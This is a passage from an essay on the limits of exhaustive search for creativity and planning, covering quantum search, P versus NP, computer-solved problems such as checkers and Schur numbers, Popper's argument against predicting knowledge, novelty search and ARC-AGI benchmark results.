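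The saving is large, but it only halves the exponent. *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues, 1996) proved that a quantum computer needs at least on the order of $2^{n/2}$ steps to search $2^n$ candidates if the problem has no structure to exploit. Lloyd's limit already applies to quantum operations, so with Grover's method the universe-sized computer could search every possible string of about 164 characters, or two lines of the book.

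The proof assumes a verifier that only answers yes or no about one candidate at a time. More informative answers help far more than quantum hardware does. If a three-wheel bicycle lock clicked whenever a wheel reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. Grover points out in *Quantum computers can search arbitrarily large databases by a single query* that an ordinary computer can find an item with about $\log_2 N$ questions if each answer lets it discard half the list. About 6.4 million such questions would locate any book in Borges's library. Nobody knows how to answer them when searching for a masterpiece, because each question would have to be something like whether half of the remaining shelves contain one.

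### P versus NP

P versus NP is roughly the problem of whether a computer can always answer such questions quickly, given a fast verifier. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which was also Aaronson's standard for a machine taking the Turing test. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If P = NP, a computer could quickly determine, for any problem in NP, whether there is a solution beginning with A, or B, or C. It could then build the solution one symbol at a time without listing the candidates.

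Most computer scientists think that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) defends this as a reasonable conjecture. Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP* gives one uncontroversial consequence of P = NP, that computers would find proofs of theorems much faster. Gödel discussed this in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. One author called a world where P = NP the "Beautiful World". Aaronson replied in *Two P vs. NP updates (neither of them technical)* that he would have called it the "Hideous World", because technical creativity would be mostly worthless there.

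A proof that P = NP would give supporters of exhaustive search something close to what they hope for, but it would make exhaustive search unnecessary rather than practical. It might also change little, because a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use, as *Reasons to care* (2013) concedes. It wouldn't lead to perfect chess, because a proof that a move wins has to cover every possible reply, and nobody knows a short proof that a computer could check quickly. Problems with no fast way to check an answer, such as picking the true theory of gravity or writing a good novel, would be as hard as before.

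A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no fast method solves every case of certain problems, but a guided search could still do well on the cases people care about.

### Where exhaustive search has worked

Several computations have settled a question about every candidate in a very large space.

| Problem | Raw space | After cutting | Computing | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions | about $10^{14}$ positions | over 200 processors at the peak in 1992, on and off for 18 years | consistency tests and some independent recomputation |
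| Pythagorean triples | $2^{7825} \approx 10^{2355}$ colourings | $10^6$ subproblems | 35,000 processor-hours | a program checked a 200-terabyte proof |
| Schur number five | $5^{161} \approx 10^{112}$ colourings | 10.3 million subproblems | 14 processor-years | a formally verified program checked a 2-petabyte proof |
| Fifth busy beaver | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ programs | 181 million programs | 45 minutes on 13 cores for the final proof | the proof assistant Coq |

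*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) showed that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The program worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. It also searched forwards from the opening, using alpha-beta pruning and a related method that concentrates on whichever positions look easiest to settle, and stopped following a line of play when it reached a stored position. Neither search would have been practical alone. Storing every position would have taken about $10^{18}$ bytes, and a perfect alpha-beta search without the stored results would have examined about $10^{21}$ positions, even on very optimistic assumptions. Together, the two searches dealt with about one in every 3.6 million positions.

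With the solution to checkers, a player can avoid losing from the start of the game, but it doesn't give the best move in every position. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that it isn't a formal proof either. The computers miscopied a single bit every few months, and each time the team had to restart from that point. The number of positions in chess is roughly the square of the number in checkers, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time.

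The two colouring problems best show how a program can cover a space without listing it. Schur's problem is to find how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a fixed set of colours, without giving all three numbers in some sum $a + b = c$ the same colour ($a$ and $b$ may be equal). With two colours, red and blue, if 1 is red then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. This short chain rules out all 16 colourings of 1 to 5 that begin with red, and swapping the colours rules out the other 16.

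A SAT solver, a program that looks for ways to satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes huge numbers of deductions like these. With five colours and 161 numbers, a contradiction that involves only 20 of the numbers eliminates more than $10^{98}$ colourings at once. Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, used such a solver to prove that five colours are enough up to 160 but not up to 161. Standard solvers could not realistically have finished, and his first attempts suggested that the proof would take many decades of processor time. He reduced this to 14 years by devising a better rule for choosing which number to split the problem on next.

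In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek had already done the same for two colours and the equation $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Valid colourings exist up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. More than half of the numbers could be removed at the start, because they belong to no triple or can always be coloured afterwards. The solver then found that every valid colouring up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 the same colour, and gives 625 and 7,800 the other one. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can take neither colour. Here too a better splitting rule, which Heule tuned by hand, cut the estimated computing time from 300,000 hours to 35,000.

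Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, describe results from SAT solvers and similar methods as examples of brute-force search, and argue that such results don't undermine the case that discovering proofs is inherently difficult. The term "brute-force" is partly fair because the proofs cover every candidate, but the solvers never generated most of the candidates and depended on good rules for deciding where to look first.

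### The fifth busy beaver

The busy beaver problem has the smallest raw space in the table, yet people worked on it for decades. It concerns Turing machines with five states and two symbols, which are programs of up to ten instructions that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. The goal is to find the most steps such a program can take before it stops, starting on a tape of 0s. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the answer as 47,176,870. Two researchers had found a program that takes this many steps in 1989, but it took until 2024 for an online collaboration to prove that no other program takes more before stopping.

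The proof builds programs one instruction at a time instead of listing every complete one. It starts with an empty program, runs it until it reaches a missing instruction, and tries every way of filling in only that instruction. If the first instruction sends the machine to the right forever, the other nine are never used, so one check covers all 794 billion ways of filling them in.

Checking the programs was the hard part, because of the halting problem. A program still running after a billion steps might stop later. The collaborators wrote a series of tests that each worked for some family of programs, but 13 programs still needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps. Blanchard and colleagues compare these programs to deep-sea life, because nobody designed them and people found them only by exploring. This supports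 enumeration, because even a list of ten-instruction programs contains behaviour that surprises experts.

With six states, the same enumeration method leaves about 33 billion programs, fewer than 200 times as many as with five. A computer can easily list them, but about 1,214 remain unresolved, and at least a dozen six-state programs appear to pose very hard mathematical problems. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value, though they quote a similar 1990 prediction about the fifth.

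The size of a search space is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The space of Pythagorean colourings is vastly larger than Lloyd's limit, yet a cluster of 800 processor cores dealt with it in about two days. The difficulty depended on whether one deduction could rule out a vast number of candidates and whether a reliable check existed.

### When good answers are common enough

Someone who needs only a good answer can stop long before the end of the list. An engineer who would accept any design in the top 1% has a 95% chance of finding one in 300 random picks, however large the space is. If a fraction $d$ of the candidates are acceptable, random search is likely to succeed once the number of tries is several times $1/d$. A machine that can check $10^{20}$ candidates is therefore likely to find an acceptable one only if $d$ is at least several times $10^{-20}$.

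But the top 1% of a space may be worthless, as it is in Borges's library. The density of good solutions tends to be high when they are short or have to meet few requirements, and it falls exponentially with the number of requirements that must be met at once. If each of ten independent requirements excludes nine candidates out of ten, one candidate in $10^{10}$ is left. With a hundred such requirements, it is one in $10^{100}$. Good versions of a long work are rare even when there are many of them. Suppose that a good 410-page book of five-letter words would still be good with any of ten choices for each word. It would have $10^{218{,}667}$ good versions, but their density in the library would be only about $10^{-1{,}700{,}000}$.

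The colouring problems have the same pattern. One solution that Heule and colleagues found for the numbers up to 7,824 leaves 1,567 numbers free to take either colour, so there are at least $10^{471}$ solutions. But once the colour of one number is fixed, 2,304 numbers have the same colour in every solution, so fewer than one colouring in $10^{693}$ works.

For Schur's problem up to 160, Heule counted 2,447,113,088 solutions, excluding versions that only rename the colours. Even with those included, fewer than one colouring in $10^{100}$ works, so random search would never find one. Good guidance can still make the problem easy. A solver finds a solution in less than a minute if it doesn't use the last colour for the first few numbers.

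In *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number*, Chen, Zhu and Long (2026) relied on such guidance to colour the numbers up to 537 with six colours, one number further than a record from 2000. They required most of their colourings to be symmetrical, so that 1 matches 537, 2 matches 536, and so on. Symmetry reduces the number of possible colourings from about $10^{418}$ to $10^{209}$, halving the exponent as Grover's algorithm does. They also fixed part of the pattern in advance, for example by filling the middle of the range with the sixth colour. Anyone can check the result by adding pairs of numbers.

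However, their search cannot show that 538 is impossible, and Heule thinks the exact sixth Schur number may be beyond any computational method. In a variant where $a$ and $b$ must differ, mathematicians have conjectured since the 1950s that five colours suffice only up to 196. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) cites a draft by Fred Rowley, who claims a value above 200 in its title. If he is right, decades of searching failed to find these better colourings. A guided search can miss a better colouring, and ruling one out takes an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof.

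### Searching for short programs instead

By these numbers, no computer that physics allows could find a long text, design or plan by listing candidates one at a time. Ventura and Brown accept this for finished works and propose searching instead for short programs that produce them. This avoids searching through the library's vast number of books, since a short program can print a long book. They draw on earlier work by Brown and Tiasa Mondol, who call an object trivial if a short program produces it quickly, random if only a long program can produce it, and interesting if short programs can produce it but only slowly.

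Even at one operation per program, Lloyd's $10^{120}$ operations would cover programs of only about 398 bits, or 50 typed characters, and the $10^{31}$ operations of all the computers up to 2001 would cover about 103 bits. Programs that run for a long time before printing anything would use up these operations much sooner. The busy beaver results show how hard it can be to tell whether a slow program will ever finish, and Ventura and Brown acknowledge that the proposed measures of value are undecidable. A time limit like Levin's avoids endless waiting but cuts off slow programs that would have produced something good. Whether the approach could work depends largely on how short a program for creative work can be, which nobody knows.

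## Whether the moves, the rules and the goal can be listed in advance

Every calculation so far starts from a search space that somebody has defined, such as the colourings of 161 numbers or the books of a fixed length. In chess the rules define the space, but someone who wants a machine to plan in the real world has to define the space herself.

### A planner in 1900

Suppose that in 1900 a planner has to find a way for people to talk across oceans from wherever they are. Telegraph cables have crossed the Atlantic for more than thirty years, but they carry only coded pulses, and a telephone call fades out long before it reaches that distance. She has an enormously fast computer and wants it to search every possible future.

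A programmer must first give the computer a list of moves. She can write down "lay a thicker cable" and "build a taller aerial", but "put a relay station in orbit" is unlikely to occur to her, and she has no reason to include "add a trace of phosphorus to silicon". She can avoid this problem by listing moves so basic that every invention can be made by combining them, such as hand movements. If a worker chooses one of ten movements each second, there are about $10^{1.6\text{ billion}}$ possible fifty-year careers. Some combinations of careers for a few million workers would produce a satellite phone.

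Next, the computer has to work out what each sequence of moves would lead to. A chess program can do this without error, but the planner has only the physics of 1900. Radio waves travel in straight lines, and the bulge of the Earth between Cornwall and Newfoundland is more than 200 kilometres high, so an exhaustive search using her model would examine a plan to send radio across the Atlantic and probably score it as a failure. In December 1901 Guglielmo Marconi reported receiving a signal over that route. The following year, Arthur Kennelly and Oliver Heaviside proposed that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back down.

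Unlike a chess game, history has no end, so she also has to pick a date at which the search stops. If she picks 1910, the best plan probably spends everything on cables, because money spent on physics laboratories won't have produced a way to send a voice across an ocean by then. A later date makes the tree exponentially larger. Shannon dealt with this in chess by scoring unfinished games, using what players had learned about the value of a rook or a pawn, but nobody in 1900 knew what value to give a physics laboratory.

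The score is hard to define in advance, even though anyone can tell whether two people are talking. When a radiotelephone service opened between New York and London in 1927, a call cost $75 for three minutes, and people with suitable receivers could listen in. The planner would have to decide whether that counts as success or whether to hold out for the telephone cable of 1956 or the handheld satellite phones of 1998. Her goal might also change along the way, like that of Deutsch's gardener, since many people now prefer to type even though their phones can do everything she asked for.

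### Popper on predicting knowledge

Popper thought part of this difficulty was a matter of logic. He wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against theories that were supposed to predict the course of history. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the book's preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. There can therefore be no scientific theory of historical development to base such predictions on, and the theories he was attacking fail.

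The argument depends on its second step, that we can't predict future knowledge. A Mises Wire article explains that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already have it, so it would no longer be future knowledge. For example, someone who predicted in 1900 how the transistor would work would have invented it then.

This means that nobody can foresee a discovery without making it, but a machine might still make the discovery early, as supporters of enumeration hope. Listing "every possible future" would therefore involve a lot of work. To describe the world of 1950 in any detail, the planner's computer would have to make half a century of discoveries itself, including those in medicine and agriculture that affect who is alive to use a telephone.

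Popper found his short argument convincing but didn't consider it a proof. He said he had a proof, which he published in 1982, that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To predict next week's answers, a machine would have to do next week's calculations now, as well as the calculation that predicts them. A larger machine outside the system might be able to predict them, but the planner's computer is part of the world whose future it is searching, and so are her rivals' computers.

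Naimisha Forest quotes him as saying that his claim applies only to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and that social scientists can still predict what will happen under given conditions. For example, the planner can predict that a thicker copper wire will lose less of the signal.

### Errors, rivals and slow experiments

Even someone who knows all the rules may not be able to calculate far ahead. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives an example with a single rule: square the current number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the next values are −1.65 and 0.8225, and the sequence continues without settling into a pattern. If the starting value is wrong by $10^{-10}$, the forecast is good for 49 steps. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extends the forecast only to 74 steps.

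On these figures, the error grows by a factor of about 1.7 per step on average, so forecasting each extra step requires a measurement about 1.7 times as accurate. Systems like this are called chaotic. Even a measurement accurate to nearly the smallest length that has meaning in physics would extend the forecast to only about 150 steps. The paper also cites work from 2019 that puts the limit for local weather forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however much data the forecasters have.

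*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that a machine with vastly more computing power than people might be only marginally better at planning. This goes too far, because a planner can often choose plans that don't depend on the details chaos makes hard to predict. An undersea cable, for example, carries calls in any weather. A planner can also correct a plan along the way, as a driver adjusts to gusts of wind without having predicted them. Chaos is a much bigger problem for a machine that has to choose a complete fifty-year plan in advance.

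Other people's responses are harder to plan for. A chess player has an opponent too, but the rules limit his replies, and she can safely use minimax, which assumes he will choose the reply that is worst for her. The planner can't list everything that companies, governments and customers might do, since their options are as open as hers and they may find out about her plan. In 1901 a telegraph company with a monopoly in Newfoundland threatened Marconi with legal action within days of his announcement, and he moved his work to Nova Scotia. Assuming the worst wouldn't help the planner choose, because governments could ban every new device, and all her plans would then get the same score.

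She can try to fill the gaps in her model by experiment, but experiments take time. The engineers of the 1956 transatlantic cable needed amplifiers that would work on the sea floor for twenty years without repair, and a faster computer can't make a component age faster. Independent experiments can run at the same time, but fifty one-year experiments that each depend on the previous result take fifty years. Engineers also can't undo a failed cable the way a chess program takes back the moves it tries.

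### The frame problem

Describing what an action leaves unchanged can be as hard as describing what it changes. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two early researchers on machine reasoning, ran into this in 1969 when they tried to express a telephone call in logic. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With $n$ actions and $m$ facts, they might need $n \times m$ such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is 100,000 statements, nearly all about facts that the action doesn't change. They called this the frame problem.

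The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name a broader meaning in 1984 with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot knows that the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, but doesn't work out that the bomb will come too when it pulls the wagon from the room. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, but the bomb goes off while it is listing the thousands it should ignore.

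Programmers have largely solved the problem that McCarthy and Hayes described, by finding compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. Dennett's version, deciding which consequences deserve attention, remains difficult. It doesn't arise in chess, because a move changes at most four squares and nothing off the board matters.

A true brute-force machine wouldn't need to judge what is relevant, because it could simulate the whole room, including the walls. This would avoid the frame problem, but it would require a complete model of the world and enough computing power to run it, and the planner has neither.

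### Concepts that nobody has named yet

A defender of enumeration has a good answer to the problem of unknown moves, which is that a text can define any new word with old ones. The word "transistor" didn't exist in 1900, but the words needed to describe one did. The first transistor had two strips of gold about a twentieth of a millimetre apart, pressed onto a piece of germanium, an element known since 1886. A list of all English paragraphs would include instructions for building it, and a list of somewhat longer texts would include instructions for purifying the germanium, which nobody in 1900 could do well enough. New concepts are no obstacle to this kind of search or to Levin's search through programs.

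The moves can be listed in advance if the list consists of descriptions, but a complete list contains almost no information. A few lines of code can print every book in Borges's Library of Babel, but the shelf number of a single book can have more than 1.8 million digits, so giving the number takes about as much information as giving the text.

*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) makes a similar point about an algorithm by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that computes every computable universe side by side, each as quickly as its own fastest program would, apart from a constant factor. The paper argues that this is not open-ended intelligence, because listing the whole branching tree of histories doesn't select a path through it. It also offers a theorem that a fixed, closed system cannot select and realise such a path by itself. The theorem applies only to histories that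 satisfy the paper's assumptions, but the distinction between listing and selecting doesn't depend on it.

The difficulty therefore moves from generating a good idea to recognising one, which may seem like progress because recognising is usually easier. Budd and Scarfe describe taste as the ability to tell what works without being able to explain why or produce it on demand. They say that people in complex, ambiguous fields use this ability by generating many candidates and picking the best. In their view, the gap between recognising and producing is wider in current AI systems, which can often recognise good solutions but produce mediocre ones from scratch, because generating takes deep structural knowledge while checking can rely on shallower pattern matching.

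Shallow checking works much less well on an exhaustive list. Suppose one recipe in $10^{20}$ describes a working device, and an excellent judge accepts every good recipe and only one in a million bad ones. She will accept about $10^{14}$ worthless recipes for every good one. Human experts don't face these odds, because they mostly judge ideas that somebody already had a reason to propose. A reader who can pick the best of ten manuscripts benefits from the extensive filtering their authors already did.

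The planner could test each recipe by having people build what it describes. This would reliably show whether a device amplifies a voice, but each test would take days or years. People would also have to purify germanium first, and the planner would have had to recognise the recipe for that too, with no obvious reason to want pure germanium.

### The diagonal argument

Some critics claim to prove that no list could be complete. They start from a standard theorem about total computable functions. These are functions from whole numbers to whole numbers that some program can compute for every input without getting stuck. The theorem is that no program can list programs for all of these functions without also listing programs that get stuck on some input.

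To prove it, suppose that a program produces such a list, $P_0$, $P_1$, $P_2$ and so on. Define a new function by $f(n) = P_n(n) + 1$. The table shows how this works for a list that starts with four simple functions.

| Function | $n=0$ | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_0$: always 7 | **7** | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $P_1$: $n$ | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| $P_2$: $2n$ | 0 | 2 | **4** | 6 |
| $P_3$: $n^2$ | 0 | 1 | 4 | **9** |
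| $f$: diagonal plus 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The new function $f$ differs from $P_0$ at 0, from $P_1$ at 1, and in general from each $P_n$ at $n$. It is computable, because a program can look up $P_n$, run it on $n$ and add 1. So the list leaves out at least one function that it should contain. Adding $f$ to the list doesn't help, since the same construction then produces another missing function.

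In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, on the site Against Professional Philosophy, Andreas Keller applies this to AI. A learning algorithm turns training data into a program, so he treats it as a way of listing programs. The list must be incomplete, so for every learning algorithm there are regularities it can never discover. He defines general intelligence as the ability to discover any computable regularity in any data, and concludes that no algorithm can have it.

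Any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s has a blind spot. If the next digit is always the one it did not predict, the program is wrong every time. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, because a short addition to the program would make it generate the whole sequence.

But the theorem doesn't prevent an exhaustive search from reaching a solution. Levin's search works through a list of all programs, which is easy to produce and includes programs for every total computable function, along with programs that run forever. No machine can remove exactly the programs that run forever on some input, so the diagonal argument, much like the halting problem, limits the checking of programs rather than their generation.

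Keller thinks people are exempt because they do mathematics and write programs, for which no general algorithm exists. But solving some cases of a problem doesn't require a method that solves them all. No general algorithm can determine which programs stop, yet the busy beaver collaboration settled the question for 181 million programs, mostly with automatic tests. People also miss some regularities, so by Keller's definition nobody has general intelligence. For example, a short program can produce a stream of digits, like those used in encryption, in which no mathematician has ever spotted a pattern.

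In a later instalment, *Creativistic Philosophy* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025), Keller calls the human exemption a hypothesis and says he will presuppose it. His evidence is that the social sciences have never become exact sciences. This is weak support, because scarce data and people's reactions to predictions would also explain it. Turing answered this kind of argument in 1950, when he pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect was free of such limits.

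Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, uses the same construction to reach an optimistic conclusion about machines. He proves that a procedure can take any such list of functions and generate one that the list lacks. He calls machines that can do this creative, and Keller takes the term "creativity" from him. Keller answers that a machine with this step built in is just another algorithm, whose own list also lacks a function. Both are right about the mathematics. A machine can always go one step beyond a list it receives, but it can never produce a complete list, and nobody has shown that people can.

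Keller doesn't think AGI is impossible to build. He suggests that it might take an ordinary program plus a physical process outside its control that occasionally modifies it, much as mutations modify organisms. He expects this approach to be slow and prone to error, because a system that goes beyond all known regularities can't use them to narrow its search.

### Two other claims of impossibility

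In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to be creative in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown capabilities in some field. They claim to have formally proved that no algorithm can show a capability that wasn't already present in it, and that AI can only show existing capabilities and combinations of them.

The strength of this claim depends on what counts as "already present". AlphaZero began with random play, and after nine hours it could beat the best chess engine. If that ability was present from the start because the learning procedure would eventually produce it, the claim is true but harmless, since a newborn who grows up to be a chemist could already do chemistry in the same sense. If the ability wasn't present, AlphaZero is a counterexample. Allowing combinations also weakens the claim a great deal,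 because every novel is a combination of letters and every program is a combination of instructions. To exempt people from the result, someone would have to show that human thinking isn't an algorithm.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that mathematics can't adequately model a system as complex as the human brain, so nobody can build a machine that matches it. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a follow-up to their book, maintains that AGI is impossible and that the standard objection, that brains are physical and physical systems are computable, establishes nothing.

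Both the claim that the brain is computable and the claim that it is not need support. *Will AI Succeed?* points out that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is not computable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, takes a similar view in a remark that Walczak quotes and disputes: "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far".

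### Searching without a goal

The last thing the planner lacked was a score that could guide her before she succeeded. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested what happens when a search ignores its goal. They used simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network, which had a limited time to get through a maze. An evolutionary algorithm bred new networks from those whose robots scored better. One version scored robots by how close they finished to the exit. The other, called novelty search, scored them by how far they finished from where earlier robots had finished, and used the exit only to determine when to stop.

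| Maze | Runs solved by searching for the exit | Runs solved by searching for novelty | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, a third as many as the search for the exit. The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the exit, and a robot has to move away from the exit before it can reach it. The search for the exit kept the robots in the dead ends and did no better than random selection. Novelty search stopped rewarding dead ends once robots had been there, so it moved on to other parts of the maze.

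Novelty search tries to cover every kind of behaviour, whereas exhaustive search tries to cover every network. There are far fewer kinds of behaviour than networks, because vast numbers of different networks drive a robot into the same corner. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could score well just by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search nearly always failed. A person also had to choose the robot's final position as the measure of novelty. When the program instead used distance from the exit, which treats equally distant places on opposite sides of the exit as alike, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

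Lehman and Stanley conclude in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score for progress helps a search reach it. The history of the telephone provides an example. In the 1880s Thomas Edison noticed an odd current inside his light bulbs. John Ambrose Fleming used the effect to detect radio signals in 1904, and Lee de Forest added a third electrode two years later. Engineers turned his device into the amplifier that made transatlantic calls possible. A planner who scored work by its contribution to ocean telephony would have given no money to research on light bulbs. This is only one successful case, though, and a planner who funded research on every odd effect in 1880 would have paid for a great deal of work that produced nothing useful.

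Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and worthwhile things without a final goal. Budd and Scarfe report a 2024 definition from Tim Rocktäschel's team at DeepMind, in which an observer tries to predict what the process will produce next. The products must be novel, meaning that they become harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, and learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts them better. Printing every book in alphabetical order fails the first test, because anyone who knows the rule can predict each page. Typing at random fails the second, because earlier pages don't help predict the next one. So neither ordered nor random enumeration is open-ended in this sense, although both would eventually produce every great book.

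### Learning the rules from experience

A machine can learn some of the rules by itself. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, played chess as well as AlphaZero without using the rules to look ahead. One network turned the board into an internal description, a second predicted how a move would change that description, and a third estimated the best moves and the likely result. MuZero searched through these predictions instead of real positions. The same method set new records on 57 Atari video games.

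MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves, but its designers still gave it a fixed list of moves and told it which were legal in the current position. It also received the final score from the game and could play millions of games to correct its mistakes.

More recent systems have learned models of much more complex worlds. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their program Dreamer had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples, by practising inside its own learned model of the game. The task rewarded each of twelve steps on the way, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe, so people had still chosen the intermediate goals. The same year Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan how a robot arm should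 pick up and move objects in a laboratory it had not seen before. People cannot supply such a picture for an invention nobody has yet conceived, such as a satellite phone in 1900.

DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world that a user can walk through and change, but the world stays consistent for only a few minutes. When Google opened Genie 3 to some subscribers in January 2026, it limited each session to 60 seconds. A world like this can look convincing without being physically accurate, so a planner can't rely on it to predict whether the amplifier would work.

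A learned model is most reliable about situations similar to its data, and no telegraph company in 1900 had records of purified germanium. But a better learner could have gone further than the planner's contemporaries did. Chemists had measured the colours of light that hot gases give off, and Max Planck worked out his law of heat radiation that year from laboratory measurements. Physicists later explained both with quantum mechanics, which also explains how a transistor works. A sufficiently good learner might have found parts of that theory in data already in print, and would then have had a reason to request purified germanium.

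## What large machine searches have found

MuZero played millions of games to learn chess, whereas most people can learn a new board game in an evening. François Chollet, who used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, thinks a measure of intelligence should capture this difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at the task therefore reveals little about how intelligent the system is. Simplified, his definition is

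$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

A brute-force learner may become very skilful, but everything it tries along the way counts as experience and lowers its score.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

Chollet published a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, alongside the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. For example, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with every enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Guessing the answer is impractical because there are $10^{100}$ ways to fill a 10 × 10 grid with ten colours. But the rules are usually short, so a program can search through rules instead.

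Johan Sokrates Wind won the first public competition in 2020 with a program that searched through chains of operations on grids. He wrote 142 operations, such as cropping and mirroring, and the program tried chains of up to four. There are about 400 million such chains, but the program saved a lot of work by merging those that produced the same grids. It kept the chains that correctly transformed all of a puzzle's examples, and solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. The competition's entries together solved 49%, mostly by similar searches. Wind's search was close to brute force, but he had chosen the operations while looking at the public puzzles.

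In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used a language model to generate programs instead of building them from a hand-built list of operations. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, including repairs of earlier attempts, and the programs were again checked against the puzzle's examples. This solved about half the puzzles in a public test set. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, reaching 85%, a common estimate of human performance at the time, would have taken about 26 million programs per puzzle.

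ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, was a response to such searches. Its designers removed puzzles that the 2020 programs had solved and added more in which several rules interact or the right rule depends on context. Longer rules are much harder to find by enumeration, because each extra step in a chain of Wind's operations multiplies the number of chains by 142. His program scored 1.6% on the new set, although at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts.

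*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls efficiency "a fundamental aspect in the measurement of intelligence" and describes the next version, ARC-AGI-3, as a test of interactive reasoning. It consists of small video games on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, which object it controls or what counts as winning, so the player starts with even less information than the planner of 1900.

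In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a machine's score for a level is $(h/a)^2$, up to a maximum of 115%, where $h$ is the number of actions a human needs to finish the level and $a$ is the number the machine needs. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026). *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the formula penalises unguided exploration quadratically. A game where the player clicks on cells has 4,096 possible clicks and nearly 17 million pairs of clicks, so trying them all would reduce the score to almost zero.

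ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts only actions in the game, so a machine that has worked out the rules can try a billion sequences in its own model of the game without losing a point. The benchmark therefore penalises brute force only when the machine carries it out in the game, whereas AIXI does all its enumerating internally.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and the Standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results.

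| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

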